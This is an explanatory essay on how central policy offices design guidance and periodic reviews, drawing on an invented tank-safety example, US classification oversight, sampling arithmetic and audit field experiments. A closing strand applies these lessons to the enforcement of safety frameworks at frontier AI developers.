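# Central guidance, periodic reviews and the enforcement of safety frameworks inside AI developers

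## What does a central policy office do, and why does it need reviews?

A central policy office writes the rules for a programme and answers for compliance with them, while other units of the organisation do most of the work. Many industrial firms run safety this way. In an invented but ordinary example, the head office of a company with twenty sites requires a colleague to measure the oxygen inside a storage tank and sign a form before anyone climbs in. A team at each site applies the rule to its own tanks and shifts. Each month the teams send head office only the share of tank entries that have a signed form, and at nearly every site it is 98% or better. Nobody at head office has watched a tank entry in years or knows that one site sent its oxygen meter away for repair three weeks ago and that its shift leader has been signing the forms in a batch on Fridays.

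### What the teams know and the centre does not

The site teams are delegated teams, meaning that they carry out the work and have authority from head office to apply its rules to that work. Head office gives them guidance, which is written direction of any kind. Guidance can be an exact rule (stay out if oxygen is below 19.5%) or a general standard (make sure the air is safe to breathe), which leaves the judgement to the person at the hatch. Head office delegates because the teams know their own tanks better than it does, but this also makes it hard for head office to tell whether they did the job.

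Economists call this a principal–agent problem, where the principal delegates work to the agent. It arises only when the team knows more than the office and also wants something slightly different. The office could simply ask the teams if they shared its aims exactly, or watch them if it could see all their work.

The difference in aims can arise without bad faith. Suppose that an entry without a test leads to a death once in 10,000 times, and that each site makes 100 entries a year. A site manager who never tests would see a death about once a century, on average. Every test takes her half an hour on a day when production is already late, and her bonus depends on production. Head office answers for all twenty sites, so if the other managers behave as she does, it should expect a death about every five years.

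Scholars of government have long disagreed about how much damage this does. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two camps. One assumes that expert officials will use what they know to mislead the legislators who delegated to them, so delegating means giving up control. The other points to how much oversight legislators carry out and assumes that it is enough. The tank company fits neither view very well. The shift leader who signs on Fridays probably thinks of it as catching up on paperwork, not as misleading anyone, and head office does oversee him, but by counting signatures.

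The gap extends beyond head office. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which is about AI companies, places it between the people who implement a policy and practically everyone else, including senior management, the board and employees in other departments. A director who relies on the policy office's monthly summary is one step further from the tank than the policy office is.

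The usual remedy is a periodic review, a check at set intervals or at set points, such as before a new tank goes into service. The team itself, the central office or an outsider can carry it out. In an audit, which is more formal, someone independent of the work compares evidence with stated criteria. The two terms overlap in practice. Homewood and colleagues observe that "compliance review" usually refers to checks against standards an organisation has set for itself and "compliance audit" to checks against legal duties, and that an audit typically offers more assurance.

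*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) defines assurance as evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective. The evidence matters because the monthly 98% would raise readers' confidence whether or not anyone had measured anything. A review that looks behind the figure can also uncover things that no figure would contain. Homewood and colleagues note that staff may tell a reviewer about breaches they have kept from senior management, though they also list the opposite risk, that staff censor themselves when a reviewer is present.

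When a review finds a problem, the organisation must take a corrective action, which is a repair with an owner, a deadline and a later check that it was done. For example, the manager of the site without a meter might have until the end of the month to buy two, and a reviewer from another site would inspect them in the spring. An email reminding all staff about tank safety is not a corrective action, because it has no owner, deadline or later check.

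### Following the rule and being safe

Suppose the reviews work. The site gets its meters, the Friday signing stops, and a reviewer on an unannounced visit finds that all twenty sites actually test the oxygen before every entry. But several of the tanks hold sludge that gives off hydrogen sulphide, a gas that can kill at concentrations far too low to change an oxygen reading. Every site follows the rule, yet workers who enter those tanks have no protection from the gas, which is the hazard most likely to kill them.

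A compliance review checks whether an organisation does what its policy requires. An adequacy review checks whether the policy would keep the risk acceptably low if everyone followed it. Homewood and colleagues draw much the same distinction, and their idea of adequacy covers both the policy and how a company implements it.

Compliance and adequacy checks need different people. A careful reviewer can do most of a compliance check with the forms, the shift rota and permission to stand by the hatch. To check adequacy, the company needs a chemist and someone with the authority to decide how low "acceptably low" is, which chemistry can't settle. Compliance checks are easier to schedule because the criteria already exist and the answer is close to yes or no, which is probably why organisations tend to do more of them. But head office would learn nothing new about hydrogen sulphide from even a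 hundred clean compliance reviews.

They can even conflict. Suppose one site had noticed the smell and replaced the prescribed oxygen meter with one that detects both gases but isn't on the approved list. A compliance reviewer would have to record a breach at the only site where the workers are safe. The sensible fix is for head office to change the list. Whether that happens depends on who reads the finding and whether the people who wrote the rule also judge it.

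### The three lines

Large organisations commonly use the three lines model to divide up the checking. The British financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms already used a "three lines of defence" approach, according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a history and critique by Protecht, which sells risk-management software. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, set out the approach in a position paper in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020. The current version, dated 8 July 2026, is one of the IIA's *Statements of Position*.

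In that text, which the risk writer Norman Marks quotes in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, management is the first line. It owns the risks and designs and operates the processes and controls. Second-line roles supply "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". Internal audit, the third line, gives independent assurance on whether all of this works. It may also advise, but it takes on no management responsibility. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) explains that internal audit reports functionally to the board, which helps it raise problems without undue influence. At the tank company, the site teams are in the first line and the head-office safety unit is roughly in the second. An internal auditor would check both and report the results to the directors.

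A central policy office fits the new definition a little awkwardly. It provides expertise and challenge, but it also issues rules that bind the sites, which looks more like management. Marks makes a related complaint about the 2020 version, in which, by his summary, second-line teams set policies and monitor adherence. He thinks they may recommend a policy, but management, and often the board, should approve it.

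In the version of the model that the July statement replaced, the IIA also acknowledged that second-line roles are part of management and "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. So when the safety unit reviews a site, one part of management is checking another, and when it reviews whether its own rule is adequate, it is checking its own work.

The usual objection to the model is that its lines are hard to tell apart. Marks asks where an information security department belongs, since it runs controls itself and also advises and monitors everyone else. Finance and corporate security are hard to place for the same reason. He doubts that the model changes any decision a board would make. Second-line teams have also become more like auditors. Internal Auditor's *The Three Lines Intertwined* describes compliance-testing groups whose methods and reports often resemble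 those of an audit function.

The IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise* shows how the second line and internal audit overlap, using an autumn 2025 survey of more than 3,000 audit and risk professionals. In the survey, 72% said their organisation used the model to define roles, but 32% said their head of internal audit oversaw or held duties in at least one second-line function. Within that group, the most common duties were enterprise risk management (57%), internal control (43%) and compliance (39%), all of which internal audit is supposed to examine from outside.

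The IIA replies that such overlap is tolerable with safeguards. *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), published in Tone at the Top, its newsletter for directors, cites the same survey, in which 80% of respondents saw no shared responsibilities that put internal audit's independence at risk. This is weak evidence, because most respondents were judging their own independence, and a count of missed problems would have been more useful than their opinions. Some of the respondents who wrote comments were less comfortable, and mentioned auditors auditing their own work and managers relaxing because "audit will catch it". The Society for Corporate Governance, whose members are company secretaries and lawyers, was more cautious in its *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026). It accepted that overlaps occur but warned of unclear roles and self-review, and asked the IIA not to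 present overlaps as a default.

Marks is right that one cannot sort whole departments into lines, but the model is still useful when applied to a single control at a time. For the oxygen test, one can ask who performs it, who would notice if they stopped, and whether that person answers to anyone who gains if the lapse goes unnoticed. The older IIA text has a suitable rule for this use, which is that internal audit should decline to give assurance on any activity it runs or has recently run, and somebody else must then provide it.

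### Patrols and alarms

All of the checks so far assume that someone goes looking for violations. The alternative is to wait for a complaint. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, gave these approaches the names that political scientists still use. They were writing about the United States Congress, which has trouble observing and judging what federal agencies do. In "police patrol" oversight, the overseer searches for violations on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures for affected people and groups to report violations, and acts when they do.

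Congress seemed to conduct few patrols, or routine inspections of agencies, and McCubbins and Schwartz argued that this could be a reasonable choice rather than neglect. They argued that relying on alarms, which other people raise when they see a problem, spares the overseer from having to inspect constantly and draws on people who have their own reasons to pay attention. Congress also has inspectors, in a sense. The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* describes the inspectors general as the internal audit officers of the federal agencies.

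A patrol misses whatever happens where it isn't looking. Suppose a site skips the oxygen test on one entry in ten. A reviewer who watches one entry, picked at random, has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A reviewer who watches twenty, a fifth of the site's entries for the year, still has a 12% chance of seeing nothing wrong. These figures assume that the crew behaves the same way with a reviewer present. More visits help, but each one takes time from the people who do the work.

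Alarms cover every shift and cost little, but they work only if somebody pulls them. That person has to notice the problem, recognise it as one, know where to report it and be willing to. On the Friday-forms shift, the worker who knows that nobody tested the air may be unwilling to report it, because he takes his orders from the man who signs the forms. Hydrogen sulphide is harder still, because a crew that has followed the rule exactly has no violation to report. Alarms suit frequent, visible harms, where early complaints can prevent later injuries. When a harm is rare and very large, there may be no alarm until the accident happens.

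### The same arrangement at an AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety framework is its published policy for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. The framework sets out what the company tests for, what safeguards follow and who decides. Homewood and colleagues report that 12 companies had published a framework by May 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

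The people who train and test a model know how long a test ran, which results looked odd and what they left out for lack of time. The board and most of the staff see only a summary. Developers are also under pressure to move quickly. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days and describe competition that rewards speed. And a developer could run every test in its framework honestly and on time but still miss a dangerous ability because the tests don't detect it, just as an oxygen meter doesn't detect hydrogen sulphide.

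Fire alarms, which rely on people to complain, are a doubtful substitute for reviews here. A company may use a new model internally before releasing it, and Gomez and colleagues find that existing external checks largely don't cover the risks of such use. At that stage the model has no customers who could complain, and anyone who could raise an alarm probably works for the company.

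## How are guidance and periodic reviews designed?

A central policy office has to decide how exact its guidance will be before it can plan a review, because reviewers can only check work against that guidance. At the tank company, a reviewer can compare the meter reading with the 19.5% oxygen limit, but under a general standard they would have to decide, perhaps weeks later, whether the person at the hatch judged well.

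### Rules and standards

Lawmakers have long faced this choice. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when someone works out what the law requires. The lawmaker does this for a rule before people act, while a judge or official does it for a standard afterwards, for the case at hand. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate question, so a twelve-page table of gas limits for different tank contents would still be a rule, though a complicated one.

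His argument is largely about the work that rules and standards require. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to research cases that haven't happened yet, while a standard takes more work to apply, because each person who uses it has to repeat some of that research. Suppose the tank company's chemist needs 200 hours to settle an oxygen limit and a test method, but only 10 hours to write the general standard. Under the standard, crews spend an extra 15 minutes per entry deciding what to measure and what reading is good enough. After 760 entries, the time crews save under the rule equals the extra 190 hours spent writing it. The twenty sites make 2,000 entries a year, so that takes less than five months.

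Suppose one tank once held an unusual solvent and a worker enters it once a year. On the same figures, a special rule for that tank would take 760 years to break even, so head office would do better to tell the site to ask a chemist before anyone goes in.

The cases also have to be similar. A single limit for very different tanks will be too strict for some and too lax for others, which lawyers call overinclusive and underinclusive. The oxygen rule was underinclusive for the tanks with hydrogen sulphide. Kaplow adds, in favour of rules, that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. For example, a shift leader can obey the 19.5% limit without phoning anyone.

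This comparison is harder when only the team knows what compliance costs, which is often the case. If the guidance requires "reasonable precautions", a site manager can claim that airing a tank for a day would ruin the week's production, and head office will struggle to tell whether she is right. An exact rule gives her less room for that argument, so a central office that doubts its teams' honesty may prefer a rule even where a standard would cost less.

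### Plans that the teams write

Some programmes suit neither approach very well, because the sites differ too much for one rule and the centre can't easily judge the results. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examines an alternative in which the government requires each firm to plan how it will reach a public goal but lets the firm choose the methods. The paper contrasts this with technology-based regulation, which prescribes equipment or methods, and performance-based regulation, which sets a result. For the tank company, a technology-based rule would name the meter to buy, and a performance-based rule would forbid any injury from bad air. A management-based rule would require each site to list the hazards in its own tanks, write a control for each and keep records of using the controls. Head office would then check the plan and the records.

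At the tank company, the performance-based version can fail to distinguish a careless site from a careful one, because both may have the same safety record. A site that never tests the air can expect about one death a century, so it has a 90% chance of going ten years without one.

Coglianese and Lazer studied cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. A food processor, for instance, works out where contamination could enter its production line, sets limits at those points and monitors them. In a 2001 working paper, they described this as moving discretion from the regulator to the firm, with the regulator then judging the firm by general guidelines.

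The centre doesn't save much work this way. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that regulators have to step in at several stages of production, and that it is often unclear what counts as "good management". Head office would have to read twenty different plans, judge whether each would keep workers safe (the adequacy review), and then find out whether the sites follow them (the compliance review).

But head office would also learn from the plans. The site that noticed the smell of hydrogen sulphide would have listed the gas as a hazard, and whoever read its plan could have asked the other nineteen sites why they hadn't. Under a fixed rule about oxygen, nobody has a reason to ask. The danger is that sites get better at writing plans than at following them, and head office can find it hard to spot a plan copied from a neighbouring site.

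### Exceptions and waivers

No guidance fits every case, so the office also has to decide who may depart from it. An exception is written into the rule in advance, as when head office states that crews needn't test shallow tanks with open tops. A waiver releases one team from a rule that applies to it, usually for a limited time and on conditions. The site that sent its meter away for repair could have asked for a three-week waiver from using its own meter, provided a contractor tested the tanks instead.

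Head office researches an exception to a rule once, but it has to consider each waiver separately. So when seven of the twenty sites hold the same waiver, the rule probably needs an exception or a rewrite. A list of waivers is therefore useful evidence for an adequacy review, and it takes almost no work to keep.

The person who gains from a waiver shouldn't be the one who grants it. At the tank company, that rules out the site manager, whose bonus depends on production, and probably her regional director too. The safety unit at head office is better placed to decide because it wrote the rule and knows its purpose, but nobody there will answer at two in the morning when a pump fails inside a tank. A workable compromise is to let the site manager grant a waiver for one shift, with a substitute precaution, and report it to head office the next morning. Each waiver should record the reason, the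 precaution, who approved it and an end date, since a waiver without an end date in effect gives the site its own rule.

The US system for classified information has stricter rules. Agencies must normally release old secrets through automatic declassification, with reviews at 25, 50 and 75 years. An agency that wants to keep a type of information secret for longer needs approval from a panel drawn from several agencies. The agency may use only the exemptions in a published list, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Because the list is published, anyone who checks a record can look up whether the exemption exists.

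### Guidance for classified information

The Oversight Office, part of the US National Archives, is the central policy office for this system and covers the whole executive branch. In 1978, under President Carter, it took over the work of a committee that President Nixon had created in 1972. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, requires the Office's director to issue binding directives to agencies and inspect them on site. The director does this under the head of the National Archives and in consultation with the National Security Advisor.

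Under the order, information is Confidential if officials could reasonably expect its unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect exceptionally grave damage. Honest officials can disagree about where serious damage begins. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026, criticises the CIA for often overruling State Department decisions to release documents. It recommends legislation requiring a task force to define "damage to the national security" strictly.

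Agencies turn the standard into rules by writing security classification guides. An official with original classification authority, the power to decide that something is secret in the first place, lists the agency's kinds of sensitive information. The guide gives each kind a level, a reason and a date or event for declassification. Other staff with security clearances then classify derivatively, copying the level from the guide or an older document into a new one.

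The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, or about 840 derivative decisions for each original one. By Kaplow's argument, it makes sense to spend a lot of time on an original decision if hundreds of people will rely on it.

Agencies divide up their guides differently. The CIA (2012) told the Oversight Office that it kept a single comprehensive guide. The Federation of American Scientists, which has long tracked government secrecy, reported in *Fundamental Classification Review Yields Uncertain Results* (2012) that the Defense Department had about 2,000. In 2009, the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, began combining its guides into one set of common requirements, with annexes that each directorate maintains. A single guide is easier to keep consistent. When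 there are 2,000, the people who write them are closer to the work, but two guides can give the same fact different classification levels without anyone noticing.

Executive Order 13526 still appears to govern the system. In August 2025 the Information Security Oversight Office wrote that the order did so "at the time of this writing", which suggests its staff thought a change was possible. According to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the board, which advises the President and Congress, was still evaluating structural reform. A post by brogers (2026) on the board's blog, *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026*, mentions no new order either.

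The Pentagon may change how its staff use the guides before the White House changes the order. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* describes a memo of 5 October 2026 that orders a trial of AI-aided classification tools within 180 days. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original decisions. A single reference would remove contradictions between guides, but it would also spread any mistaken entry to everyone who relies on it.

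### The review cycle

Every review needs a scope, which is the list of units, rules and records it will cover. When the Information Security Oversight Office inspects an agency, it examines training materials, document markings, the use of original classification authority and how well the security staff run the programme. It used to review classification guides separately from its site visits, but planned to combine the two from fiscal year 2025. This seems sensible, since even a well-written guide can go unread, and reviewers only learn that by talking to the staff.

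The next decision is when to review. Reviews can be scheduled or prompted by an event. In March 2025, *The Atlantic* revealed details of a group chat on the messaging app Signal about American military strikes. The DoD Inspector General (2025), who investigates the Defense Department from within, later examined an email that the military command had marked Secret and sent to the Defense Secretary about 17 hours before those strikes. The Inspector General compared the email with Executive Order 13526 and the command's own classification guide, and found the classification consistent with both. Because the guide existed, the reviewers could check the classification level without working out for themselves what counts as serious damage to national security.

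Complaints can also start a review. The Information Security Oversight Office investigates complaints from inside or outside the government, in addition to conducting routine reviews. Its *ISOO Reports* also lists a 2006 audit of why agencies had withdrawn declassified records from public access.

Periodic reviews stay on schedule only if there are enough staff to do them. A separate Pentagon agency inspects the contractors that hold classified information. It carried out more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025 but completes less than 40% of the inspections it is supposed to make, according to HSToday's *Improved Risk Management and Stakeholder Engagement Needed*, which summarises findings by the US Government Accountability Office.

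The Information Security Oversight Office has far fewer visits to allocate, and made five in fiscal year 2024. A government-wide exercise in 2012 counted 25 agencies with significant classification programmes. At five visits a year, each would be visited about once every five years, even if inspectors visited no other agencies. For 2025 the office developed a method for choosing agencies by risk, based on security incidents, training records, agency size, the number of people with original classification authority and the results of earlier inspections.

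Agencies also inspect their own programmes and report to the Office, which gives it some information between visits and about places it can't visit. This information can be unreliable. The Knight First Amendment Institute explains that the Office has published no government-wide totals of classification decisions since 2017 because the agencies' data were so poor and inconsistent. In 2024, one agency reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but the inspectors found that most of them were email replies or forwarded emails.

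On site, inspectors from the Information Security Oversight Office aim to read about 1% of the derivatively classified documents that an agency reports, plus three to five originally classified ones if there are any. They check the markings, the stated classification source, and whether the level is too high or too low. They also interview staff. At one agency, the classification guide met the requirements, but none of the employees interviewed used it or knew it existed. Four people there held original classification authority, but none had used it in nearly 15 years.

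In a finding, the reviewer compares what they saw with the requirement. Across its five inspections, the Information Security Oversight Office read 161 classified documents and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. The most common was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. This is a paperwork error, but without the list nobody can later check whether the classification was right. Four of the five agencies mainly used information that other agencies had classified, so the 34% is weak evidence about the agencies that produce the most classified information.

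The results for the guides were worse. Inspectors reviewed nine guides line by line from the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and only one met all the requirements. Two lacked a signature or failed to name the proper official, two failed to give a classification level for each item, and one didn't properly specify when to declassify. Three gave no specific reasons or left too much of the decision to readers, who then had to apply part of the original standard themselves.

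Executive Order 13526 requires agencies to suspend people's authority to classify information if they miss required training, but only one of the agencies whose training the Information Security Oversight Office examined was actively removing such people from classified systems. Four agencies couldn't prove that everyone with original classification authority had taken the yearly refresher.

Corrective action follows a finding. The Office wrote to the senior official responsible at each agency about the faulty guides and suggested possible fixes. It also has stronger powers, such as requiring an agency to declassify information after a violation.

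Closure is the later check that the repair worked, and it is easy to do badly. An agency could close the finding about missing source lists by sending the inspectors a new training slide, but a sample of documents that staff wrote after the training would be better evidence. If a third of those documents still had errors, the finding should stay open.

The review cycle ends with a report to someone who can act on the pattern it finds. The Information Security Oversight Office reports to the President every year. Its 2024 report concluded that many people with original classification authority across the government don't need it for their agency's work. An inspection of one agency could not have supported that conclusion. A list of unmarked documents would not have led to it either, because the conclusion is about the rules for who should hold the authority.

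### Reviewing the guides every five years

The classification system also requires agencies with original classification authority to review the adequacy of their guidance at least every five years. The Department of Justice's *Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2012) says the review is meant to ensure that guidance reflects current circumstances and to identify information that no longer needs protection. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fundamental Classification Guidance Review (FCGR)* records completed rounds in 2012 and 2017, and the Office has published agency summaries from the 2022 round. On that timetable, the next round is due in 2027.

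The agencies conduct the reviews themselves, and the Office seems to have worried from the start about how hard they would try. Aftergood (2011) reported in *ISOO Spurs Agencies to Perform Classification Review* that the Office told senior officials the review was more than a formality and had to be systematic and comprehensive.

In the first round, agencies reviewed 3,103 guides and cancelled or consolidated 869 of them (28%), the National Archives announced. The Defense Department alone eliminated more than 400 of its 2,000. But an agency can merge two guides without declassifying anything in them, so the number of categories of information declassified would have been a better measure of the review than the number of guides. The FAS at first thought that something unusual had happened but was unsure how significant it was. Its later assessment, *Fundamental Review Leads to Some Reductions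 in Secrecy*, was slightly more positive because agencies had declassified at least some categories of information.

Inspectors' findings in 2024 are a further reason for doubt. Agencies had already reviewed their own guidance in three rounds, yet eight of the nine guides that the Office chose to examine were deficient, some in ways as basic as a missing signature. Nine guides are a small and probably unrepresentative group, and some may have been new, but a missing signature is about the easiest fault for a self-review to catch.

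### How much a sample can find

Reviewers nearly always read a sample, and their chance of finding a fault depends on its size. If a share p of all records has a fault and a reviewer picks n records at random, each record is free of the fault with probability 1 − p, and all n are free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one faulty record is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of records with the fault | 20 records | 59 records | 161 records |
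|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 95% | over 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 15% |

If 5% of records have a fault, a reviewer who reads 20 at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one fault, and one who reads 59 has a 95% chance. If only one record in 1,000 has a fault, reading 59 gives about a 6% chance, and the reviewer would need to read nearly 3,000 to reach 95%. The last column uses the number of documents that the Oversight Office read in 2024, which is more than enough to find a common marking error but would probably miss a one-in-1,000 fault.

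The chance of finding a fault depends on the number of records sampled rather than their share of the total, at least when the sample is a small part of the whole. This makes the Office's 1% target weak for small agencies. At an agency with 100,000 classified documents, a 1% sample is 1,000 documents, which gives a 63% chance of finding a fault that affects one document in 1,000. An agency with 300 documents would review only three, with a 14% chance of finding a fault that affects 5% of them. A fixed minimum sample for small agencies would help more than a higher percentage for every agency.

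The formula also assumes that the reviewer picks entries at random and recognises every fault. If the reviewer recognises only half the faults, the 95% in the table falls to 78%. Picking at random is often hard. At the site where the shift leader signs forms in a batch on Fridays, a reviewer who always visits on a Tuesday might never see a bad entry. Dividing the entries by shift and drawing some from each would be better.

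Suppose one fault occurs in 5% of records and does one unit of harm, while another occurs in 0.1% of records and does 1,000 units. The rarer fault causes about 95% of the total harm. A reviewer who checks 59 records will almost certainly report the common fault and almost certainly miss the rare one. A manager who reads that review will probably spend the year fixing the common fault.

Selecting agencies by risk, as the Oversight Office now does, somewhat improves the odds of finding the rare fault. If the fault is three times as common at the selected agencies, a review of 59 records has a 16% chance of finding it instead of 6%.

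### How long a breach lasts

The interval between reviews determines how long a breach can continue. If a breach starts at a random time and lasts until the next review finds it, it lasts half the interval on average, which is six months with yearly reviews and two and a half years with reviews every five years. If an office completes only 40% of its yearly reviews, spread evenly, the actual interval is two and a half years and a breach lasts 15 months on average.

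That assumes the next review always finds the breach. If each review finds it with probability q, the average wait is the interval multiplied by (1/q − 1/2), because every review that misses it adds another interval. With yearly reviews of 20 records and a fault in 5% of records, the average wait is about 13 months. With yearly reviews of 59 records and a fault in one of every 1,000 records, it is about 17 years.

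Periodic reviews can miss short breaches, which may end before anyone arrives. The site in the first example had no meter for three weeks, and a yearly visit on a random day has about a 6% chance of falling in that period. To detect the breach later, the reviewer would need records that the shift leader can't fill in afterwards, such as the repair shop's receipt or readings stored in the meter.

Surprise visits make it harder for a team to tidy up beforehand, but they can lengthen the wait between a breach and the next visit. If visits come completely at random, averaging one a year, that wait averages a year, twice as long as with visits at fixed yearly intervals. One visit on a random day in each calendar year is a good compromise, with an average wait of seven months. Only field experiments can settle whether the prospect of a visit makes people behave better in the meantime.

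Routine sampling therefore works well for common, persistent faults, such as missing source lists or unsigned forms, but badly for rare and severe ones. For those, an organisation can check every case in a narrow class. If the tank company's crews enter the sludge tanks forty times a year, a second person with a meter for both gases can attend every entry. Reviewers can also sample for conditions that precede accidents, such as an uncalibrated meter, since these are much more common than the accidents themselves. A near miss, such as a worker climbing out dizzy, should trigger a review that day.

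## Do audits and inspections change what people do?

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors usually choose where to go. If they visit workplaces that have just had an accident, those workplaces will look more dangerous than the rest. And because some accidents are bad luck, the same workplaces will probably do better the next year whether or not they were inspected. According to the *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) from AISP, a policy research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, even studies that compare inspected sites with similar uninspected ones can be highly inaccurate. The best evidence comes from the few studies in which researchers were able to have inspections assigned at random.

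### Audits of village roads

In 2003 the Indonesian government was using a World Bank loan to help villages surface their dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the materials, hired the workers and explained its spending at open meetings. Only 30 to 50 people usually came, most of them from the village elite. The government's audit agency checked about 4% of the projects.

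Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 of these villages in East and Central Java. After learning how much money they would get but before starting to build, 283 villages in randomly chosen subdistricts were told that the agency would definitely audit their road and that the auditors would read out their findings at a village meeting.

Theft doesn't show up in a village's accounts, so Olken made his own estimate of what each road had cost. Engineers dug ten holes at random points in each finished road and measured the layers of sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some sand blows off trucks even when nobody steals any, so the team also built four short test roads to measure how much material is normally lost.

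In the villages without a promised audit, 27.7% of the spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in the audit villages. If audits had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. The evidence is stronger when the analysis also includes culverts and retaining walls, which gives a fall of 9.1 percentage points, but one analysis of roads alone gives a fall of only 4.8 points. Olken summarises the effect as a fall of about eight points, or roughly 30% of the missing money.

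The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to change what people did. Auditors visited one village in each subdistrict during construction and went to the others only after the engineers had finished measuring. Olken found no significant difference between villages already audited and those still waiting.

Still, almost a fifth of the money went missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural. Half the villages hadn't kept the daily ledger properly, and 38% hadn't followed the rules for choosing suppliers. The findings were informative, since villages with better administrative scores had less money missing. But a missing receipt for cement doesn't prove theft, so officials had less reason to fear prosecution than to fear the voters. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced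 re-election within two years. Olken estimates that only about 6% of the money went missing in those villages.

Some of the dishonesty may have shifted to hiring, because the auditors examined the accounts and the road but not who got the jobs. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audit villages than in other villages. Olken acknowledges that officials who expected an audit might have hired people they trusted to work hard. He thinks favouritism is more likely but describes the evidence as suggestive.

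In the same villages, Olken also tested a form of fire-alarm oversight. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, so a village head can fill the room with supporters. Olken's team sent 300 or 500 extra invitations per meeting, and attendance rose by about 40%. In some villages, each invitation came with an anonymous comment form. With either measure, total missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

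The invitations did reduce missing wages, by 14 to 22 percentage points, but had no effect on missing materials, which made up most of the cost. Workers at the meetings could demand their own pay, but no individual loses much when the gravel is laid too thin. The comment forms seem to have reduced missing spending by 5 to 9 points when schools handed them out, though not all the estimates are statistically significant. They had no effect when neighbourhood heads handed them out. The heads apparently gave the forms to people who liked the project, since the comments they collected were more favourable even though more money was missing.

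An audit cost about $335 and reduced missing spending by about $468, so it paid for itself even without counting the longer life of a better road. But each village took part only once. Olken warns that auditors who return year after year may become easier to bribe, and suggests rotating them.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

The auditors in Java worked for the government, but in many industries the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat has used this arrangement since 1996, when its High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure the pollution and send a report to the plant and the state regulator. A firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors can lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants and auditors said that a report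 could cost as little as $200 to $300. Taking the measurements cost more than that at most plants, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on all 473 plants that needed such an audit in two industrial regions. A random half of the plants carried on as before, and the researchers changed four things for the rest. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could no longer look for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. The auditor received a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to pay for real measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent technical agency then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. At that rate, an auditor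 who invented readings at ten plants would have about a 90% chance of facing at least one re-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the agency's.

To measure the old system, the researchers also had the agency re-check some of the other plants without warning. At those plants, 29% of audits gave a reading below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked suspicious.

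The new arrangement made auditors 80% less likely to report a false pass, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the terms of the work, not from better auditors.

The plants also polluted less. When the researchers measured emissions at all the plants about six months after the last audit visit, average pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much readings normally vary. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

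Every plant in the treatment group got all four changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy improved the reports further in the second year, but that comparison wasn't randomised. An organisation that can make only one of the changes might do best to choose re-checks, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no re-checks could still stay at home and invent the readings. An AI developer that hires its own outside reviewer creates the same conflict of interest as a plant that hires its own auditor.

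### Why more visits may add little

The same economists tested whether an Indian environmental regulator could cut pollution by sending its own inspectors more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), they doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen set of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The plants' compliance improved only slightly.

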